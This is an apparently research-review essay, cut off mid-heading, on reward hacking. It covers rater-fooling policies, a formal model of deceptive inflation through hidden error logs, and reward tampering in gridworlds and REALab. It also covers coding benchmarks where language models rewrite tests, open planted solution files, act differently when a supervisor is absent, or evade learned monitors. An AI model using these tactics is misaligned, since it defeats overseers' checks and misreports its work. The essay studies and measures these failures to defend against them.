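Even careful raters can approve bad work if they don't see the evidence of what went wrong. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. People watched pairs of video clips and chose the better one. The policy learned to place the robot's hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

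In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used the same method on simulated robots and Atari games, and scored the results with a known true reward. Their experiments mostly excluded flaws that the evaluator couldn't see. The standard robot tasks penalise large torques, the turning forces at the joints, but the researchers removed those penalties because a person watching a clip can't see torques. Many runs also used a synthetic evaluator, a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so it missed nothing. Human evaluators saw clips of only one or two seconds. In Qbert, the policy trained on their choices never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because such short clips were confusing.

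### Two kinds of limited view

Either the policy or its evaluator may lack information. Pan and colleagues varied how much the policy could observe by testing more of the simulated population for infection. They computed both the proxy and true rewards themselves, so no evaluator had to guess what had happened.

Their proxy that measured traffic speed only near the merge left out the rest of the road. A person would guess what happened there and let the guess affect the score, so a policy could raise its score by changing the guess. Evaluators may also have to guess about the future. In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, customers rated the chatbot before learning whether their purchase suited them.

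Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an evaluator who guesses. A run of the policy is a sequence of states, s, with a true return G(s), the total reward over the run. The policy sees every state. The evaluator sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file, and assigns a probability B(s′ | O(s)) to each sequence s′ that might lie behind it. The perceived return is the average over these possibilities:

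G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′).

When evaluators compare two runs, they usually choose the one with the higher perceived return, more reliably when the difference is large. Given unlimited comparisons, a standard reward model learns the perceived return up to a constant. Training therefore raises the policy's average perceived return, J_obs, instead of its average true return, J.

A run's overestimation is the amount by which its perceived return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. Underestimation is the reverse. Averaged over a policy's runs,

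J_obs − J = overestimation − underestimation.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation when its overestimation and perceived return are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows overjustification when its underestimation and true return are both lower, because it puts too much effort into making its work visible. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. Neither definition requires intent to deceive.

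Their main theorem assumes that the same states always produce the same observations. Suppose training finds a policy with the best perceived return, but this policy is worse than the truly best one, which looks worse to the evaluator. The trained policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Moving from the truly best policy to the trained one raises J_obs and lowers J, so J_obs − J increases. By the equation above, that can happen only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as a lower bound on the evaluator's error, which must favour the worse policy by at least as much as that policy loses in true return.

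### Hidden errors and needless logs

In Lang and colleagues' first example, a policy installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics cards. The evaluator reads only the log. If the policy switches off error messages, a failed installation leaves no trace there. The true return is 11 if both installations succeed, 1 if the policy stops after the drivers, −4 if CUDA fails visibly and −5 if it fails with the error hidden.

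Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator thinks the policy is equally likely to have stopped or to have hidden a failure, so it estimates the reward as (1 − 5)/2 = −2.

| Choice after installing the drivers | True return | Perceived return |
|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 |
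| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training selects the policy that hides errors, and the evaluator overestimates its return by 1.5 on average, which is deceptive inflation. The policy benefits from hiding errors as long as the evaluator rates a silent log above a visible failure. In this example, that happens when the evaluator thinks the probability of a hidden failure is below 5/6, so an evaluator who was 80% sure that a silent log concealed a failure would still reward the policy for hiding errors.

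If the policy always hides its errors, every silent log comes from a failure, so the evaluator's beliefs are wrong. Lang and colleagues show that an evaluator who knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly would estimate its average return correctly, but they call this case unrealistic.

In the second example, the policy has installed Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful installation normally prints nothing, but a verbose option produces a long log that the evaluator would prefer not to see. Success adds 5 points, failure subtracts 1, and the verbose log of a success also subtracts 1. The table counts only these points and again assumes a 50% chance of success. When the log shows no output from the NumPy installation, a sceptical evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that it succeeded, and a trusting one thinks there is a 90% chance.

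| Choice after installing Python | True return | Perceived by the sceptic | Perceived by the truster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install NumPy normally | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install NumPy with verbose logs | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The sceptic's feedback produces needless logs, which is overjustification, while the truster's feedback produces a policy that skips the work and gets credit for it. More suspicion therefore doesn't always help, and in the CUDA example it can do harm. If the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the policy should stop after the drivers. But an evaluator who is 90% suspicious of silence leads the policy to attempt the installation openly, just to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

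Lang and colleagues trained reward models on a synthetic evaluator's choices in these two worlds and found the best policy for each. The policies switched behaviour almost exactly where the theory predicted. A testbed with a known true reward can therefore contain this kind of error if the program that produces the labels receives less information about what the agent did than the program that computes the true reward.

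### What a model of the evaluator can recover

Standard training treats evaluators' choices as if the evaluators had seen everything the agent did. Lang and colleagues also asked what a learning algorithm could recover if it knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly and accounted for them.

The answer depends on the task. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the policy switched off error messages. The true return is 11 in both cases. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, only the average of their returns affects any comparison. Returns of 111 with errors switched off and −89 with errors visible have the same average, so they would produce the same feedback. A learner that settled on those values would train the policy to switch off error messages. Neither more data nor a more rational evaluator can rule out these values, because the evaluator's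 choices contain no information about the difference between the two returns.

Two return functions are indistinguishable if their difference has the same average under the evaluator's beliefs for every possible observation. Lang and colleagues call the remaining uncertainty, apart from a harmless constant, the ambiguity. The NumPy example has no ambiguity because the evaluator can identify other runs whose returns determine the value of skipping NumPy, and the value of a silent success then follows from the average of the two. A correct model of the evaluator's beliefs therefore makes it possible to recover the true return function.

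Lang and colleagues compared standard training with the corrected method in four settings. Standard training never found the best policy, while the corrected method found it in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because ambiguity remained. They also prove that if there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the learned return. Applying the corrected method outside toy worlds would be much harder, because someone would have to specify what each evaluator believes after reading each log, and people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex system.

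An agent can hide information even when its reward is correct. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study an assistant that shares a person's goals but must learn what they are. They prove that the best assistant must sometimes choose an action that gives the person less information than an otherwise equivalent one. It may do so to communicate something only it knows, to find out what the person prefers, or to simplify a decision that the person would otherwise get wrong more often. A person who knows the assistant's policy becomes less certain but can still hold well-calibrated beliefs, so they call this interference rather than deception. A testbed would need to measure the true return as well as count suppressed messages, because the count alone can't distinguish interference from deception.

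### When graders read only the final report

The evaluator's limited view is a practical problem with language models that use tools, because they may take many actions before writing a short answer. Li and colleagues trained three models to answer questions using a search tool. They also gave the models a forbidden tool with access to the correct answers, and rewarded only success at the task. The table gives percentages before and after training. A use counts as undisclosed if the model presented the forbidden tool's output as an ordinary search result.

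| Model | Used the forbidden tool | Succeeded without it | Undisclosed use, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.2 → 99.7 | 15.8 → 0.0 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.9 → 99.9 | 27.6 → 0.0 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1 → 100.0 | 33.2 → 0.0 | 5.2 |

This is deceptive inflation by Lang and colleagues' definition, because the reward gave full credit for answers the model got by breaking the rules. But in most cases the model did not give a false account of where the answer came from. It received the same reward whether or not it disclosed that it had used the tool.

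In a role-playing task by Li and colleagues, where the model could admit or conceal its own mistakes and motives, the deception rate of Qwen3-8B fell from 69% to 31% after this kind of training. This contradicts their statement that the training drove deception to nearly 100% in all their tasks.

Inaccurate reports are common in finished models too. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files and compared their reports with records of their tool use. A file counted as covered if at least one line unique to it had reached the model. By this lenient standard, the model missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. It claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 213, and admitted to it in 152. Models that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted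 defects about 1.8 times as often as those that had covered every file. The experiment shows how much a grader could miss by reading the report alone, but it can't show that a grader's limited view caused the false claims, because it didn't train any model on its reports.

In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) tested whether people could tell from the text alone if a model had followed a required procedure, such as opening files one at a time. The majority of nine raters failed to recognise any of the 15 sessions in which the model had complied. If evaluators undervalue honest work in this way, Lang and colleagues' model predicts that training may favour proving the work was done, even when this lowers the true reward.

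Shin also argues that text-only rewards make the gap between words and actions inevitable and that no reader of the text can detect it, but both claims are too strong. A text-only reward gives the same score to two policies that write the same text, so it doesn't by itself favour the one that skips the procedure. Something else has to favour that policy, such as a convenient shortcut. When Shin removed the tools that let models delegate or batch the work, compliance rose from 0% to 75%. The second claim relies on a theorem that processing a signal can't add information about its source, but the text may already contain some clues. Language-model judges classified 40–53% of Shin's cases correctly on average, against about 33% for random guessing.

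A model can also report falsely because it saw only part of what happened. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), models that are told a tool has failed report the failure honestly, and mostly invent results when nothing in their input declares one. But *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) examined 3,600 responses from six models after failures that the models could see, and found false claims of success in 22.8% of responses under ordinary instructions. An instruction to be transparent reduced this to 9.3%, and a structured format for evidence reduced it to 0.8%. To locate the error, researchers need to compare a report with both what the model had seen and what happened. Smyth and colleagues did this by checking each claim against records already available to the model.

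### Why a gold model can't show this error

The failure is mainly causal, because switching off error messages raises the perceived return by changing the log, without improving the installation. By the test in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the failure should disappear if an evaluator only selects among runs of a policy that never hides its errors, because a silent log then means that the policy stopped. The failure is also partly extremal, because beliefs that fit ordinary runs can be badly wrong about the runs that training produces. Although the policy manipulates the proxy, it needs no goal of its own to do so, so the failure is not adversarial in the narrow sense.

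Here, the policy's actions determine what the evaluator misses. Shin calls the gap between words and actions regressional, but that label fits an imprecise measurement whose errors are independent of the goal.

A gold model that reads the same text as the proxy cannot reveal this failure, because it gives two runs with the same text the same score, even if the agent did the work in only one of them.

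The CUDA example shows that this is true even of an ideal gold model. Suppose that before training, 10% of silent logs conceal a failure and the rest mean that the policy stopped. The most accurate score for a silent log is then

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4.

A visible failure scores −4, so a policy trained on these scores learns to hide its errors. Every silent log then conceals a failure worth −5, but the gold model still gives it 0.4. A proxy that matched the gold model perfectly would have no fitting error and would still reward hiding errors. Making the gold model larger wouldn't help, because the missing information isn't in the text.

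Researchers could avoid this by giving the gold model the full record of actions and the proxy only the final report, then training on the proxy and watching the two scores diverge. Lang and colleagues' toy worlds have this asymmetry, and Li and colleagues' tool records provide it for language models. How much a gold-model study loses without this asymmetry depends on the task. Gao and colleagues' policies answered instructions without using tools, so the text contained nearly everything they did. When a model edits files, runs programs and then summarises its work, the summary may leave out most of the behaviour that matters.

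## What do small worlds with a corruptible reward signal show?

In the model of Everitt and colleagues, the policy receives only each state's observed reward, which may differ from the true reward, as it does when a household robot's sensor short-circuits in the shower. This difference doesn't have to involve an evaluator's beliefs, whereas a policy that switches off error messages changes them. We might hope that a policy could work around faults in the observed reward if it knew they were possible.

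In general, a robot can't tell from its observed rewards which ones are corrupt. Suppose it observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 when it bakes cakes. Perhaps baking is truly worth 0.6 and the shower 0. But different sensor faults could produce the same observations in a world where baking is worth 0.4 and the shower 1. The robot has identical experiences in both worlds, so it behaves identically. Its true rewards in the two worlds therefore always add up to 1 per step, so doing better in one means doing equally worse in the other.

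Everitt and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem about regret, which is how much less true reward a policy gets than the best policy for its world. If every true reward function and every fault is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

They then assume that designers can guarantee that some states are free of faults, and that at most q of the other states are faulty. Even with two faulty states, both ordinary reinforcement learning and an agent that treats the observed reward as evidence about the true reward, instead of as its target, can still lose almost all the available reward. Both agents observe a state's reward only while they are in that state, so they never get a second reading that could expose a false one.

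One remedy is to let the robot learn about a state's reward from other states, for example by asking someone in the kitchen what showering is worth. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be free of faults or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of faulty states. If q is 2, at least three of any five readings must be correct, so the majority is right. The proof assumes that faults depend on where the robot is when it gets the reading, so it doesn't cover a person who is wrong about showers and would give the same wrong answer in every room.

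The other remedy, quantilisation, is to choose at random among all the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. If a fraction f of the states is faulty, the average regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √f)²,

or about 0.06 when one state in a thousand is faulty. This bound requires high rewards to be common and the policy to be able to stay wherever it likes. Everitt and colleagues tried the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four good tiles, depending on the version, were truly worth 0.9. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each action leads to, settled on the faulty tile.

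| | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, four good tiles | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Random choice above 0.8, four good tiles | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Q-learning, one good tile | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Random choice above 0.8, one good tile | 0.98 | 0.05 |

With only one good tile, lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised the true reward to 0.38. Randomness helps most when good options clearly outnumber faulty ones.

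### Buckets, supervisors and switches

In the tomato world of Leike and colleagues, each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, so a policy that waters them has to keep moving. A policy with the bucket over its head can stand still and collect the maximum observed reward. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, and both learned to use the bucket. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that this test can seem unfair, because the policy's observations don't distinguish the bucket from an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler that waters every plant at once. This is another case of the mirror-image problem.

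In their absent-supervisor world, the policy earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. The short path crosses a tile with a 30-point penalty. The true reward always includes this penalty, but the observed reward includes it only when a supervisor is present, which happens in half the episodes. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that taking the short path unsupervised scores 47 in observed reward and 17 in true reward. Avoiding the tile takes only a few extra steps, but the unsupervised observed reward still favours crossing it. Both algorithms learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent.

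Rocks and Diamonds, a gridworld from 2021, lets the policy change the reward rule. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses a version in which diamonds add one point per step and rocks subtract one. Flipping a switch raises the observed reward for rocks to 10 points but leaves the true reward unchanged. A policy that flips the switch then maximizes its observed reward by collecting rocks, which the true reward still penalizes.

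### A reward stored in movable blocks

In these gridworlds, the designers wrote a special rule to create each fault. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) was designed to let tampering arise from the ordinary physics of a three-dimensional simulation. An avatar collects apples, and the policy receives its reward as a number encoded by the distance between two blocks. A program sets the distance to the correct value, but the avatar can push or carry the blocks. Moving one block changes the next reading, while moving the other changes all later readings as well. The simulator still counts the apples collected, so the true reward stays exact. The experimenters measure tampering as the difference between the number written and the number read.

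Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained policies in this simulation and tested a remedy. A supervisor scores how good an action would be, including its long-term consequences. At each step the policy chooses one action to carry out and independently draws a second action for the supervisor to score. It learns only from that score.

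Suppose collecting apples deserves a score of 1 and moving a block deserves 0, but moving a block adds 10 to the next score the policy reads. If the policy does each half the time, the average readings are as follows.

| Action scored | Score for the action carried out | Score for an independent query |
|---|---|---|
| Collect apples | 1 | 6 |
| Move a block | 10 | 5 |

In the last column, tampering adds 5 on average to both scores, so the true difference of 1 remains and training favours apples. Uesato and colleagues prove this in general for tampering that adds the same amount to the score of every query. Without that assumption, the result can fail. If moving a block added 10 only to scores for block-moving, those scores would average 5 and scores for apples would average 1, so training would favour tampering. They note that many realistic forms of tampering don't satisfy the assumption.

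The table gives their results for a task in which the avatar could collect small apples and then unlock a door to a large one.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Secure reward that the avatar can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
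| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The 6% in the first row must be accidental, because that policy gained nothing by moving the blocks. Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from approval alone. A policy that maximises only the next score has no incentive to seek out the blocks, and these policies tampered only when collecting apples brought them close. The approval scores came from a network trained on the true reward, a far better supervisor than most real tasks would have.

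The detector was a neural network trained to recognise tampering. It caught every case of tampering by a policy trained without it, but it added another set of errors for a policy to exploit. A policy trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

### Remedies that bring in the missing information

Opryshko and colleagues' method screens experiences before the policy learns from them. It first uses data that contain no hacking to learn to estimate how much reward a policy earns. When a new experience brings a surprising reward, the method trains two copies of the policy for a while, one with the experience and one without, and scores both with its current estimate. If the copy trained with the experience scores lower, the method discards the experience. In Rocks and Diamonds, a copy that learns from the altered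 reward pushes rocks, and it scores lower because the estimate still counts rocks as a loss.

They tested the method in four gridworlds and on three simulated robots with planted faults. One robot arm, for example, received a single bonus of 50 points after staying in a small region for 15 frames. Ordinary training led to hacking, while the new method did about as well as training on the true reward. The method also admitted every experience in a version of their box-moving task where an unexpected bonus didn't interfere with the real goal.

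But the method's results depended heavily on the starting data. For the gridworlds, these data came from copies of each world with the fault removed, and without them the method did no better than ordinary training. Training on a frozen reward model learned from the clean data was enough to match the true-reward policy in five of the seven tasks. In the tomato world, the method also needed a simulation that tracked the real tomatoes instead of the view from under the bucket. The clean data play the same role as the fault-free states in Everitt and colleagues' theorem.

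The cleaning world shows the same dependence exactly. Hand-coded policies had shown that hiding dirt scored as well on the proxy as removing it. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* then trained a network on the proxy, using one fixed layout. The final policy covered dirt twice and delivered none to the bin, scoring 23 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. A second policy learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning and lost 2 points each time it covered dirt or ended an episode still carrying some. It also scored 23 on the proxy, but delivered two of the four pieces of dirt.

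The paper proves that, over an episode,

gain in proxy reward = true reward + number of penalised events.

Subtracting one point per event would therefore have left exactly the true reward, and subtracting two leaves the true reward minus the number of events. The policy never observed the true reward directly, but the penalty gave it equivalent information. The designer could write that penalty only because they already knew the ways to cheat.

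### Language models in the gridworlds

Çağatan and Zhao trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in text versions of four gridworlds, including the absent-supervisor world and a boat race. In the race, a model earns points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction and can keep earning them by stepping back and forth over one tile. Models of every size learned to do this. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached an observed reward of about 22 and a true reward near 0, although completing laps would have earned about 50.

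Çağatan and Zhao blame the models' initial competence. A model that can read the grid heads straight for the nearest reward and never happens to complete a lap, so training has no lap to reinforce. In the absent-supervisor world, neither prompts that encouraged exploration nor a longer record of past moves solved the problem.

In their results there, the observed and true rewards were about 25 and 10 in two of the three runs with 7 billion parameters, and about 40 and 25 with 14 billion. Both gaps are 15 points, as we would expect if the policy crosses the penalty tile in every unsupervised episode, since the observed reward then omits a 30-point penalty in half the episodes. But a policy that crosses the tile in every episode can average at most (47 + 17)/2 = 32 on the observed reward. The smaller model may have ignored the supervisor. The larger one scored above 32, so it must have behaved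 differently when the supervisor was present, the behaviour that Leike and colleagues designed this world to detect.

Çağatan and Zhao tested existing models in the tomato world without training them there or telling them the goal. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the observed reward and 3.4 on the true one. It may have exploited the bucket or just wandered into it. A high true reward can be equally misleading. In a world that tests whether policies avoid being switched off, one Qwen model scored well because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect.

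### Interfering with the measurement

Most of these failures are causal. Watering changes the tomatoes, the tomatoes change what the policy sees, and what it sees determines the reward. The bucket changes the view without changing the tomatoes. Covering dirt, moving a block and flipping the switch also affect the reward but not the goal. In each case the policy intervenes on the proxy itself, as a teacher does by changing the grades. Krakovna and Kumar also classed tampering as causal. The test in *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the same classification, because if a researcher picked the run with the highest observed reward among policies that never used the bucket, its tomatoes would probably be well watered.

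The absent-supervisor world is an exception because the policy can't affect whether the supervisor is there. The reward leaves out a penalty in half the episodes, which is a scope error. Leike and colleagues mention a version by Stuart Armstrong in which the agent can block the supervisor's view, and that would be a causal failure.

In the boat race, the policy exploits a badly written reward without tampering with the reward signal. Everitt and colleagues count both badly written rewards and tampering as corruption, whereas Kumar and colleagues separate them and study only tampering. REALab assumes that the feedback is correct until the avatar interferes with it, so it excludes evaluator error.

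### Does it matter that tampering is so easy?

The designers of these worlds put the fault where a policy will find it. The bucket, for example, is one cell on a small grid. Kumar and colleagues had to adjust the distance between the blocks and the apples, because policies never learned about tampering when the blocks were too far away. The 78% tampering rate therefore depends partly on where they put the blocks, and we can't use it to predict how often a deployed system would tamper.

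A policy also doesn't need to understand its evaluator to tamper in these worlds. It reaches a high reading by chance, and training reinforces the actions that led there. Kumar and colleagues intend the blocks to stand for human supervisors too. But they acknowledge that an avatar can learn to collect apples without learning anything about the blocks, while an assistant has to learn how its user thinks in order to help, and could use that knowledge to influence the user's ratings.

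Discovering tampering by trial and error may still be realistic. Kumar and colleagues point out that when each action is powerful, even complicated tampering may take only one action. For example, a language model that can run commands may need only one to alter a test file.

The best defence of these worlds is that they isolate the incentive to tamper from the ability to tamper. Uesato and colleagues draw this distinction and argue that a training method that rewards tampering in weak systems may also reward it in more capable ones. Making tampering easy lets researchers study the incentive before systems have much ability. Kumar and colleagues therefore call REALab a valid but incomplete test. A method that fails there is suspect anywhere, but one that passes may still fail in a real deployment.

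I expect the defence to hold better for failures than for remedies, because each remedy relies on something the designers guaranteed, such as clean starting data or tampering that affects all queries equally.

These experiments don't show whether a policy would tamper because it foresaw the benefit. Researchers could test this by placing REALab's blocks too far away for a policy to reach by trial and error, then telling a language model how the blocks store the reward. If the model went to the blocks before training had ever rewarded it for moving them, past reinforcement of tampering could not explain the choice.

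## Do coding and tool-use testbeds capture attacks on the grader?

Programming suits reinforcement learning because tests can grade a language model's code automatically. But a model can pass the tests without doing the task, for example by writing code that recognises the test inputs or by changing the tests. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that developers have to design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

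Researchers can measure this failure by taking the true reward from another check, which the model can neither see nor change.

### A puzzle with an editable test

In Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzle, the model can rewrite the problem file and the test file, but the true reward always depends on the original numbers and target.

Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 7, and the target is 22.

| What the model does | Proxy reward | True reward |
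|---|---|---|
| Answers 3 × 5 + 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Answers 3 + 5 + 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers 3 + 5 + 7 and changes the target to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Answers 3 + 5 + 7 and makes the test accept everything | 1 | 0 |

Only the last two rows count as hacking. A model that finds the right answer and rewrites the test anyway earns both rewards, so the hacking rate doesn't include this case.

Because only two of eight models learned to cheat from this reward alone, Khalifa and colleagues asked whether an earlier stage of training could make the others cheat. Developers often fine-tune a model to imitate a stronger one before reinforcement learning, so the researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Without being asked to, o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, and the filter kept those solutions because they passed. Cheating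 solutions made up about 1.2% of the final dataset, or fewer than 200 examples.

The fine-tuned models rarely cheated at first, but several learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96.3% of problems, while Llama 3.1 8B's cheating rate stayed near zero and two smaller models' rates stayed below 20%. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B's cheating rate stayed near zero and its true reward reached about 0.78.

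The examples also seem to have influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without any fine-tuning, always changed the target.

In a further experiment with 2,000 fine-tuning examples, models started cheating later when 5% of the examples were hacks than when 10% or 20% were. Because the dataset's size was fixed, the number of hacks rose along with the proportion, from 100 to 200 and 400. We therefore can't tell from this experiment which of the two matters, though Khalifa and colleagues attribute the difference to the proportion alone.

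To see whether the behavior carried over to other tasks, they tested the trained models on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. The models were given up to three tests per problem, and the rest were hidden. Another language model judged which of the solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks, such as code that just returned the expected outputs. The share of hacks rose from 3% before any training to 38% after it for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 4% to 41% for a version of Qwen built for coding.

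Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit proxies, since they cheated in a different way than they had in the puzzle. That is plausible, but the share could also rise if training on puzzles made the models worse at ordinary programming, because fewer honest solutions would then pass the visible tests.

### Where the other loopholes come from

Roth and colleagues test only finished models. They give each model a simulated file system while it plays text games such as Wordle, and they plant four ways to cheat: a file with the solution, a bug in the game's rules, a file that reveals an opponent's instructions, and a file that lets the model add to those instructions. Across 21 games and 12 models, the average hack rate was 17.2%. A run of three games counted as hacked if the model cheated at least once. The rate was 34.8% for buggy rules and 12.7%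 for solution files.

Only one of these temptations, the bug, is a flaw in the grader, the program that judges the play. A model that opens a solution file takes an answer it should have worked out, but it doesn't attack the grader. Roth and colleagues also concede that a weak model may trigger a bug by accident, and that a model may open a file out of curiosity.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* plants a folder of solutions and tests in 89 realistic command-line tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of runs when given no warning, in 15.9% when told in general terms to avoid unintended solutions, and in none when told not to access solution or test files. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them more often with the general warning (59.8%) than without it (47.7%).

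A note in the folder is supposed to tell models to stay out, but it only describes what the files are for. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, matched its solution to them, told the user what it had done and offered to start again. The software counts this as a hack, although many users probably wouldn't.

A model's hacking rate on one such benchmark is also a poor predictor of its rate on another. Among four models tested on three benchmarks, GLM-5.2 hacked most often on the command-line tasks and least often on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating.

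In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) looks for loopholes that arise from the ordinary structure of a task. The benchmark gives models multi-step jobs, such as cleaning records, searching logs and speeding up a program. Grading scripts and other useful files sit near the input files, as they do in some public benchmarks. Thaman says that the standard version contains no planted exploits. However, the description of the set-up mentions decoys, and a hardened version removes a decoy folder, so the designer seems to have added some of the temptations.

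A program outside the model's reach recomputes the correct results, while software searches the record of the model's actions for six types of exploit: using leaked information, tampering with the evaluation, skipping required steps, exploiting weak output checks, tailoring answers to visible tests, and disrupting the grading. Among 13 models, the newest from November 2025, exploit rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A hardened version, which had stricter checks and gave models access to fewer files, reduced the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and barely changed how often the models succeeded.

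No model was trained in this environment. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training, had a hacking rate of only 0.6%. Thaman treats this comparison as strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with hacking, but acknowledges that all of the two models' later training differed.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes djinn, a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed verifier, and a secure verifier supplies the true reward. The designers planted the flaws and put hints about them in the problem descriptions, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages. Even so, Qwen 3 models were very slow to learn to hack, if they learned at all, unless prompted to look for hacks.

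EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used about 25% of them, while Qwen used fewer than 5%.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) introduces three environments for comparing ways to suppress hacking during training. In the coding environment, Qwen3-4B earns 3 points if its program passes the tests and 0.5 points if it compiles. The designers left a loophole that lets the model's code replace the function that runs the tests. All ten standard training runs ended with the model hacking, though it was given no examples of hacking or instructions to hack.

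The real tests reveal exactly which answers are hacks, so the researchers could also build a monitor that is always right, then make it less accurate by reversing some of its verdicts at random. Suppose a monitor with 90% accuracy subtracts 3 points from every answer it flags. A hack then earns on average

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

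Honest attempts therefore earn more reward, but only if the model can solve more than 20% of the problems. With a 70% accurate monitor, it would need to solve more than 60%. The monitor's errors are random, so the model can't learn to exploit them. Wong and colleagues found that language-model judges and monitors that read the model's internal activity did worse than random-error monitors of similar accuracy, because the model learned to evade them.

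Their other two environments don't involve an attack on the grader. One rewards detailed biographies, and the model learns to invent facts. In the other, a patient suggests a diagnosis that is right half the time. The model earns 1 point for the correct diagnosis and 0.5 for a wrong one that agrees with the patient. Always agreeing earns 0.75 on average, and a model that ignored the suggestion would need to be right almost 75% of the time to do as well. So although Wong and colleagues call agreement a suboptimal strategy, it may be the best one for a model that is poor at diagnosis.

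| Testbed | Who supplied the loophole | Are policies trained there? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues | Designers, copying a pattern from real training | Yes | 2 of 8 models hack without earlier examples |
| Roth and colleagues | Designers | No | Average hack rate of 17.2% |
| Thaman | Mostly the ordinary structure of the task | No | Exploit rates of 0–13.9% |
| EleutherAI | Designers, with hints in the prompt | Yes | Qwen 3 models hack little or not at all |
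| Wong and colleagues, coding | Designers | Yes | All ten standard runs hack |

The training results differ widely, even though all three testbeds use Qwen models. This may be partly because the models differ in how often they try an exploit before any reward reinforces it. Lyu and colleagues found that this frequency helps predict which flaws of a judge a policy learns to exploit. The cheating examples in Khalifa and colleagues' fine-tuning data probably raised this frequency.

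### Acting on a grader and reasoning about it

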